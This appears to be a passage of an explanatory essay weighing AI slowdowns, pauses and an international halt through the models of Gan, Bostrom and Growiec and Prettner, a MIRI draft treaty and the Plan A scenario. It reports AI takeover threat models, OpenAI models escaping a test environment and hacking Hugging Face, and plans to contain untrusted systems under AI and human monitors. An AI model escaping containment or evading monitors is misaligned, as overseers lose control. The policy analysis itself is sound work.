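The model covers the 18-month period in the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control, arrives at a monthly rate of

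$$[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,]\,e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. The function $h(F)$ is the danger of running a model of that capability for a month, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each step to a stronger one. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both dangers.

Slowing down doesn't by itself make this world safer, because the company takes the same steps and spends more months running dangerous models. A slowdown helps mainly by giving people time to learn more about safety.

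Gan's regulator makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly rate of 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The second is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival could otherwise overtake. Gan then works out whether the regulator can keep both:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would create a rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
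2. If all computing power went to safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 plus 12.
4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. Gan then considers a workable policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance its models. After those 12 months it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original development path, a year late, with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research.

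Both promises hold under that policy if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

The 13% figure understates the sacrifice. Customers would get no AI services from the company for 30 months, so they would lose all of the value from the first two years. The five-year loss is small only because Gan assumes that AI becomes much more valuable later.

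If the regulator knew that research was at least as productive as assumed, it could choose a cheaper policy. The company would learn for 7.5 months, then use 21% of its computing power for development, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. The table gives the risks at the assumed productivity.

| Policy | Productivity needed, as a share of the assumed level | Service value lost over five years | Service value lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe |
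|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling | None | None | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put 5% into safety | 108% | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 100% | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

Gan doesn't convert service value into dollars, so the following estimate is rough. If AI services at full speed would be worth an average of 10% of today's GDP a year to Americans, they would be worth $42,500 a person over five years, and losing 13% of that would cost about $5,500. The break-even would then be about 0.055 percentage points. If the services would be worth 100% of today's GDP a year, the break-even would be 0.55 points.

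Those thresholds are low enough that people who put the risk far below 75% might still accept the policy. Gan shows that if the risk at full speed is smaller, and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the productivity needed stays the same. By the same proportions, someone who puts the risk at 1% should expect the policy to remove about 0.9 points of it, enough to justify the cost on either assumption about the services. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should expect a cut of about 0.09 points, which justifies the cost only on the first assumption.

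### How far to trust the model

Gan's most important inputs are judgements rather than measurements, because they come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. These include the 18 months, the 75% risk, the 12-month deadline and, indirectly, the assumed productivity of research. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, then calculated how productive research would have to be to achieve that. The result was that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

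Gan's model assumes that a year's pause would work, so it can't be evidence that one would. It is useful for showing what else must be true if that assumption is right, and what happens if it is wrong.

If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns make catastrophe more likely. Compute floors that delay the final model by a year would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A model lag would raise it by 16.8 points, because the lag slows development most towards the end, when the models are most dangerous.

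A 12-month pause at the very start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. The company would have more computing power when it resumed, so it would spend less time running each of the more dangerous models that followed. But that result depends on the assumption that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. Many people who worry about pauses fear that unused computing power would pile up and allow a sudden, dangerous leap once the pause ended.

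The best time to slow down is also disputed. In Gan's main scenario, a pause is most useful at the beginning, because the first models are fairly safe to keep running and anything people learn protects all the later ones. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when smarter AI systems can help with the research, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a later pause can be worth more. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, but waiting that long lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing at once.

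If half of early knowledge becomes outdated and nothing else changes, learn-then-replay needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. So it is important to find out whether methods that work on today's models still work on stronger ones. OpenAI's patches against escaping agents are useful, but nobody knows how much they would help against a much more capable system.

Gan's model also represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline, whereas a real rival might speed up, slow down or steal the leader's work.

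### How large the American lead is

In August, the AI Futures Project put the US lead over China at about four to eight months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

A slowdown wouldn't necessarily shorten the lead by its full length. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by using algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would have less to copy if US development stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would then take about a year to close the four-to-eight-month gap, which means it would advance at a third to two-thirds of its present speed. At that rate, a six-week stop by every US company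 would shorten the lead by two to four weeks.

A delay by one company may harm the country less. The US lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, so if Anthropic stops for six weeks and OpenAI doesn't, China gains little or nothing. Anthropic, its customers and its investors bear the loss.

### Whether to keep the lead or spend it

Opponents of slowing down argue that the United States should not give up any of a lead of only a few months, because it may not get that time back. If China overtook the United States, Americans would lose their influence over how the most powerful systems develop. President Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei partly shares the concern, and one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause is that authoritarian states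 must not build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project replies that a lead is useful because it gives a country time to be careful. If a US company is eight months ahead, it can spend several of those months on safety research and still finish first. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. The Institute for Progress likewise wants tighter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the US lead and allow more time to manage the risks.

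Both sides can agree that a longer lead is valuable and still disagree about when to use it. But a country that never uses its lead gets no safety from it, except through any bargaining power the lead provides.

Anthropic's policy makes caution depend on having a lead. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a policy gives the least protection when several companies are close together, when each is also most tempted to skip precautions. The November delay seems to go further than the policy requires, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

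Another reason to want a lead is to influence other companies. Amodei says Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. But as thezvi points out, Amodei accepts that a company can do this from second place, so the argument doesn't require Anthropic to stay in front.

How much of a lead is worth risking depends on how dangerous it would be to lose it. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if the United States stays ahead at full speed, and a slowdown would cut it to 8%. Suppose also that the risk would be 20% if China took the lead, because Chinese developers would be less careful. If $p$ is the extra chance that the slowdown lets China overtake, the slowdown lowers the overall risk when

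$$(1-p) \times 8\% + p \times 20\% < 10\%$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 17%. If the slowdown cut the American risk only to 9.5%, $p$ would have to be below 5%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that a slowdown can be worthwhile even if it makes losing the lead somewhat more likely. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be a disaster in its own right should accept a smaller chance of it. Someone who thinks Chinese developers would be just as careful has no reason to fear that losing the lead would make a catastrophe more likely.

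Slowing down to improve security could also leave the United States with a larger lead over China when it matters most than racing would. The AI Futures Project says US companies are far from being able to protect their models against a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon after they finished. Anthropic is using its delay partly to improve security. Amodei says the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal.

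### Talks between the United States and China

If China also slowed down, the United States could go slower without giving up its lead. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could help the two governments respond to an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

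The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways to check that each side follows them. This preparation could make an agreement much less disruptive. The AI Futures Project thinks that without it, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could tell whether the other was using them only to serve customers. With reliable checks, customers could keep using existing AI while training stopped. The group estimates that the United States can gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, but an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

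## Delaying superintelligence by years

A delay of years would allow far more safety research than the pauses of 2026 did, but it could also lead to far more deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, its earlier arrival would have saved many of the people who died during a delay.

Each year, 0.78% of the world's eight billion people die. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year raises the average person's risk of death by 0.78 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, that costs $78,000 a person, compared with $30 in the illustration for the short pauses. If new treatments would take ten years to reach patients, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year, but the extra deaths would come ten years later.

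Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much delay is worth the harm it causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient but is the only alternative to dying of the disease. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

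### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Superintelligence in the model brings rejuvenation treatments that give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

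If a launch kills everyone at once with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

If the risk of extinction is 97%, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years of life averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can already expect.

The threshold is much lower if success brings less. If success would give people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. But doubts about radical life extension don't lower it much unless they are very strong, because even a small chance of an extremely long life provides almost all of the benefit. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, and otherwise expects no gain from success, would still expect 176 years on average if the launch went well, which puts their threshold at 77%.

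### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom models this choice by supposing that 2.5% of people die each year before launch, which gives an average of 40 years left to live. If the risk of extinction is now 20%, the effects of waiting a year are:

1. The 2.5% who die during the year each lose an 80% chance of living 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone alive today, that costs 28 years a person.
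2. People also get about one more year of ordinary life before taking the risk, so the net cost is 27 years.
3. Each percentage point off the risk of extinction is worth 14 years, so the risk must fall by about 1.9 points to make up for the wait.

In general, waiting pays while the risk falls each year by more than

$$m_0(1-p) - m_1$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $p$ is the present risk. If success would bring only 60 years, $m_1$ is 1.67% and the required fall at a 20% risk is just 0.33 points a year. Above a 33% risk the formula gives a negative number, so waiting pays even if the risk never falls. That is the same threshold as in the now-or-never model.

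In the model, research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The table shows the best delay for the 1,400-year case, calculated with the model's formula.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
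| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, a year's delay reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Very fast progress makes waiting well worthwhile at first, but within a year or two there is hardly any risk left to remove. The longest delays are best when the starting risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

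In the model, launching can be the best choice even at a risk that most people would find shocking. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best plan is to wait almost nine years and launch when it reaches 32%. Life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. Waiting for the risk to fall to 1% would take 76 years, and by then 85% of the people in the model would have died.

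But the model can also justify delay. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a year's slowdown cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If a takeover would kill everyone, a fall of less than 1.5 percentage points would be enough to justify that year under Bostrom's rule. Someone who accepts the project's numbers should therefore want the slowdown, even if they count only people now alive and expect success to give those people 1,400 years of life.

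### The model overstates deaths during a short delay

A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The estimate is too high because the model has a constant risk of death for everyone, whatever their age. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so an average of 40 remaining years is consistent with few deaths in the next ten years and many more later.

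The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. If the risk starts at 20%, a year's wait is justified at the actual death rate of 0.78% when it lowers the risk by about 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.9 in the model. If research removes a twentieth of the risk each year, the risk falls by one point in the first year. That is too little to justify waiting in the model, but enough at the actual death rate.

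The error matters less for delays of several decades, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. It still biases the model towards launching early, and correcting it would make the waits in the table considerably longer where progress is slow.

### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom also considers people who give less weight to later years of life. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years lived now, and 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also makes waiting more attractive. At a 20% risk, a year's wait is justified if it lowers the risk by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 without discounting.

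Discounting can have the opposite effect if superintelligence would also make life much better. Suppose a year of life after success is worth twice as much as a year now. Discounting at 3% then raises the fall in risk needed to justify a year's wait from 2.0 points to 2.9, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Using a utility function from health economics, he values $x$ years of life at $x^{0.74}$, so each extra year adds less than the one before. On its own, this change lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%. When he also assumes 3% discounting and a doubled quality of life, the threshold is 61%. Delays become somewhat longer, but the general pattern remains.

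This is fairly mild risk aversion. Ignoring discounting, someone with those preferences and 40 years left to live would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years. Many people would probably refuse. Because they are more risk-averse, they should want a longer delay than Bostrom's main results suggest. Nobody has had to choose between ordinary lifespans and ones of over a thousand years, so it is hard to know whether estimates from ordinary medical choices apply.

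### Why Bostrom favours a short pause near the end

So far the model assumes that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could study that system instead of guessing what it would be like. They could run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, and then a long slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

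Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and six months of study would halve it. That would remove ten percentage points, while Bostrom's rule requires only about one point to justify a six-month delay. If research then removes a twentieth of the remaining 10% each year, another year would reduce the risk by only half a point. The rule requires 2.2 points for a year's delay, or about 0.6 with the actual death rate, so by either figure the pause should end.

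In his scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He sums up the idea as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many of the scenarios he would also speed up development before the pause, to reach the productive period sooner while keeping the total delay short.

Testing can make the pause more useful. In one version of the model, nobody knows the system's true risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. The system typically launches within a year or two unless it starts out very dangerous. But the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to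 act on the results.

Better medicine could also justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, most could expect to be alive in 50 years. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year delay for safety research would then carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year delay at today's death rates.

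The case for a late pause has two weaknesses. First, the model assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so keeping a finished system in the laboratory poses no danger. But the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so even testing can be dangerous. Second, in Gan's model, which includes the danger of running a system month by month, waiting for the best moment to pause brings much less advantage.

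The other weakness is that the pause may never happen. Bostrom recognizes that a company with a lead of a few months can take extra care only until a competitor catches up. If developers hurry towards superintelligence and then can't agree to stop, they get the speed without the safety. Anyone who doubts that a late pause will be possible has a reason to take an earlier one, even if each month of it buys less safety. (Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.)

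### A planner who accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a far more cautious conclusion. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner choosing for the whole of society. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI never causes extinction. With it, everyone dies immediately with probability $p$, and otherwise consumption grows by 30% a year. The planner goes ahead only if

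$$(1-p) \times W_A > W_0$$

where $W_A$ is total welfare with fast growth and $W_0$ is total welfare without it. In their baseline case, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction at some later date, the planner would accept it only if that date were at least 196 years away.

These results depend mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner's utility from consumption $C$ is

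$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}$$

and a higher $\theta$ means that the value falls faster. When $\theta$ is 1, utility is logarithmic, as in the home insurance example, so fast growth keeps making life better. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 45%. When $\theta$ is 1.5, as in the baseline, utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. If $\theta$ is 2, the planner accepts only about 0.001%.

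The baseline result is so low because people in the model already have very close to the maximum welfare. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the amount a person needs to survive. Their published thresholds fit a starting value of 47,000, which looks like annual consumption in dollars, with survival set at $1 a year. At that value, welfare today is 99.5% of the maximum, so no amount of growth could compensate for much risk.

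With that starting value, the formula also makes an extra year of life worth about $20 million at a consumption of $47,000 a year, which is 80 times the $250,000 implied by the regulators' value of a statistical life. A survival level of about $3,500 a year would match the $250,000 and is much more realistic. With everything else unchanged, the planner would then accept a risk of up to 17%. So the 0.28% is a poor guide to what a planner with ordinary values and $\theta = 1.5$ would accept.

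### What separates 97% from 0.28%

Both papers compare life without superintelligence to a gamble on something better, but they differ on what success would bring. Bostrom expects people to live 35 times as long. Growiec and Prettner expect much faster growth and include no gain in lifespan. In Bostrom's model, if people live no longer but each year is 0.28% better, the highest acceptable risk is also 0.28%.

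The table shows how much the now-or-never threshold depends on the main assumptions. The 0.28%, 0.001% and 45% figures come from Growiec and Prettner, and the rest follow from the formulas above.

| What success brings | Other assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | No discounting | 97% |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 3% discounting | 44% |
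| 60 years of life instead of 40 | No discounting | 33% |
| 60 years of life instead of 40 | 3% discounting | 15% |
| 30% growth, no longer life | 3% discounting, θ = 1 | 45% |
| 30% growth, no longer life | 3% discounting, θ = 1.5, a life-year worth $250,000 | 17% |
| 30% growth, no longer life | 3% discounting, θ = 1.5, a life-year worth $20 million | 0.28% |
| 30% growth, no longer life | 3% discounting, θ = 2, with the same starting consumption | 0.001% |

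Jones's earlier finding that people might accept large risks from AI if it also cut death rates helps to explain the gap. The finding comes from a 2024 paper that models a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom, the answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A rich person has little reason to risk death for more wealth, since they already have most of what money can buy, but has more reason to risk it for a longer life, because they would be risking some years of life to gain more of them.

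Adding longer lives to Growiec and Prettner's baseline has the same effect. Someone who counts only people now alive, discounts at 3% and expects 1,400 years of life instead of 40 would accept a risk of about 44%, even if growth itself made life only 0.28% better.

Growiec and Prettner's planner might not agree, because the two papers also differ in whose welfare they count. Bostrom's model treats each death as the loss of everything that person might have gained, and gives no weight to anyone born later. Growiec and Prettner's planner adds up the welfare of a society that continues indefinitely. When one generation dies, another replaces it, so total welfare doesn't fall. Extinction is much worse in their model because no one is born afterwards.

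They accept that lower mortality would strengthen the case for AI. But when they consider how much it might matter, they compare AI with other causes of extinction, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which they think are far less dangerous. They don't compare it with the 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom's argument is about.

### Would the model approve of killing 97% of people?

One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out a footnote in which he lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model does not distinguish between a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certain death of 97% of people. It would justify killing 7.8 billion people so that the other 240 million could live for 1,400 years.

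Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares at all about the future should find the gamble on extinction even worse, because 240 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it doesn't account for how fairly people share the gains. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the expected consequences are the same. Random selection would give everyone the same chance but lead to extremely unequal outcomes, which some people think is bad in itself.

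He is right about what the simple model shows. But as the reader pointed out, launching is also the best choice under the later models at high risks, such as the 32% in the earlier example. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress doesn't help much either if a company or government knows the risk and launches. Inequality may explain why the certain death of 97% of people seems terrible, but it doesn't make the gamble on extinction any better.

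### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers people's lifespan and well-being but largely ignores their other preferences. He thinks an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and neither he nor Bostrom has survey data.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon who thinks an operation would increase a patient's life expectancy still needs the patient's permission. If the patients are everyone alive, they will disagree about when to operate, and Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch.

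Bostrom allows for people caring about one another. Grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people might prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Concern for humanity as a whole doesn't cancel out in this way. A childless person of 80 may want the human race to continue, and nobody has an opposite wish to offset it.

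Other readers raised this objection too. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral view as the whole truth, but that a sensible overall view might give it some weight. He also thinks it is useful to work out what one part of ethics implies before combining it with others.

Häggström regards the paper's stated limits as a way for Bostrom to avoid responsibility for its conclusions. That seems too harsh, since Bostrom says in the title that the paper concerns existing people. But Häggström has a point about the practical advice. With "swift to harbor," Bostrom tells developers to hurry, which is good advice only if the considerations he leaves out don't outweigh the ones he includes.

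The model also assumes that failure would kill everyone instantly. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the acceptable risk of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction. Some readers replied that survivors might suffer fates worse than death, for example if a few people used the AI to dominate everyone else. If such outcomes are at all likely, the model's thresholds for acceptable risk are too high.

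### If future generations count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in a 2003 paper on what he called astronomical waste. He argued that for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He estimated that every second of delay in colonizing nearby galaxies loses the chance for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it.

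In the 2026 model, at a 20% risk, the same percentage point justifies a delay of about six months, or about 22 months with the actual death rate. Little of the difference from the 2003 paper reflects a change in Bostrom's views about AI. He already wrote in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more emphasis on speed, because advanced technology can help those now alive only if it arrives before they die.

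Most people's views probably lie between the two. Suppose someone discounts at 3%, expects 1,400 years of life from success and thinks humanity would survive without superintelligence. If they cared only about their own life, they would accept a 44% risk. If they also valued humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, they would accept 28%. If they valued it ten times as much, they would accept 7%.

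Bostrom's readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Some pointed to rules for storing nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and others to falling birth rates. Governments spend far more on people alive now than on protecting later generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. But many people who would rather spend money on themselves than on their descendants would still be horrified by the end of the human race.

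If Häggström is right that most people would refuse even a 1% risk, on these assumptions they must value humanity's survival more than 75 times as much as the rest of their own lives. Or they may not want to live to 1,000 as much as Bostrom supposes.

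## An enforced international halt

A halt would cost more than a pause or a pacing rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a halt in detail, in a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published it in November 2025.

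### What the draft treaty would forbid

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to recruit every other country. Its members would limit the size of training runs, the number of AI chips outside monitored buildings, and some kinds of research.

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but couldn't retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

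Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to exceed the ban's 10²⁴ limit.

The draft would also ban research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it on scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

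Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen H100 chips can finish a 10²² FLOP run in about a week. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

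### Verification, enforcement and duration

Inspectors would watch the declared data centres in person and with cameras, and measure how much power the chips used. The two governments would also interview AI researchers, offer asylum to whistleblowers and use their own intelligence agencies. If they suspected a secret project, they could demand access to a site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory, though a refusal would warn the other.

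If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined. The draft says such attacks must stop once the threat has gone, and forbids using them to take territory or overthrow a government.

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think this could take decades. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

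The treaty's proponents concede that it would have serious drawbacks. People would go without beneficial new AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers.

They don't estimate these costs in money, but the treaty would preserve much of AI's value. According to Semafor, today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if work on more advanced models stopped. If the halt still cost 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, the total would be $85,000 per American, ignoring growth and discounting. The halt would then break even if it cut each person's risk of death by 0.85 percentage points.

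The treaty would probably be more burdensome now than when Scher and colleagues wrote it. They chose to restrict training rather than use partly because the models of 2025 didn't seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. By late 2026, Anthropic was using its models to help build their successors. A treaty signed now might also have to restrict what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

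### Would a less costly plan work?

Scher and colleagues ask this question themselves and consider several cheaper plans:

- **Fewer countries.** If the United States stopped alone, they think China would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up in a couple of years.
- **A later stop.** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that wait might stop too late.
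- **Better defences.** Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may always be easier to carry out than to prevent.
- **Alignment research by AI.** AI systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and people may not be able to trust the stronger ones.
- **A shorter halt.** Five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments should prepare for a long halt, and can end it early if they find they don't need it.

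The last reply has the most bearing on how much a halt would cost. If five years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 4%, another fifteen could remove at most four more percentage points, at about three times the cost of the first five. Those extra years might still be worthwhile, but they need a separate justification.

Preparing for a long halt is a good way to deal with uncertainty about how hard alignment is, as long as governments can end the halt early. The draft makes that difficult because the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt after the other thought it was safe to end it.

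### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a less drastic deal called Plan A. *AI 2040* is written as a story about what would happen if the United States made good decisions from now on. In the story, a deal with China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal starts much like the draft treaty. Governments declare their chips and stop all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint supervision. The two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, and companies can sell the resulting models around the world. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a summary of the story, the countries stop nearly all further progress around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost every task. They spend the following years using those systems to work on alignment.

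News reports differ on how long the slowdown lasts, perhaps because development stops more than once in the story. Semafor says Plan A pauses development for a couple of years. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describes development spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Banned above a fixed limit | Stops at first, then resumes under a rising ceiling |
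| Most capable general AI during the deal | Roughly today's level | Top human experts |
| Superintelligence | When researchers agree it is safe, possibly after decades | About 2040 |
| Who does the alignment research | Mostly people | Mostly AI systems |

People should lose far less under Plan A, because they would still get most of the benefits of advanced AI during the deal. In the story, economic growth reaches double and then triple digits, and AI systems cure various diseases in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

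But it would carry more risk than the draft treaty while it lasted. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the story, explains the safety plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). People wouldn't know whether the expert-level systems were trustworthy, so they would keep them in sealed data centres, where other AI systems and human monitors would watch everything the systems did. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026, so it is hard to be confident that this would work. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

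### Whether a long halt would last

The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. Its first objection, in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in a more hostile world.

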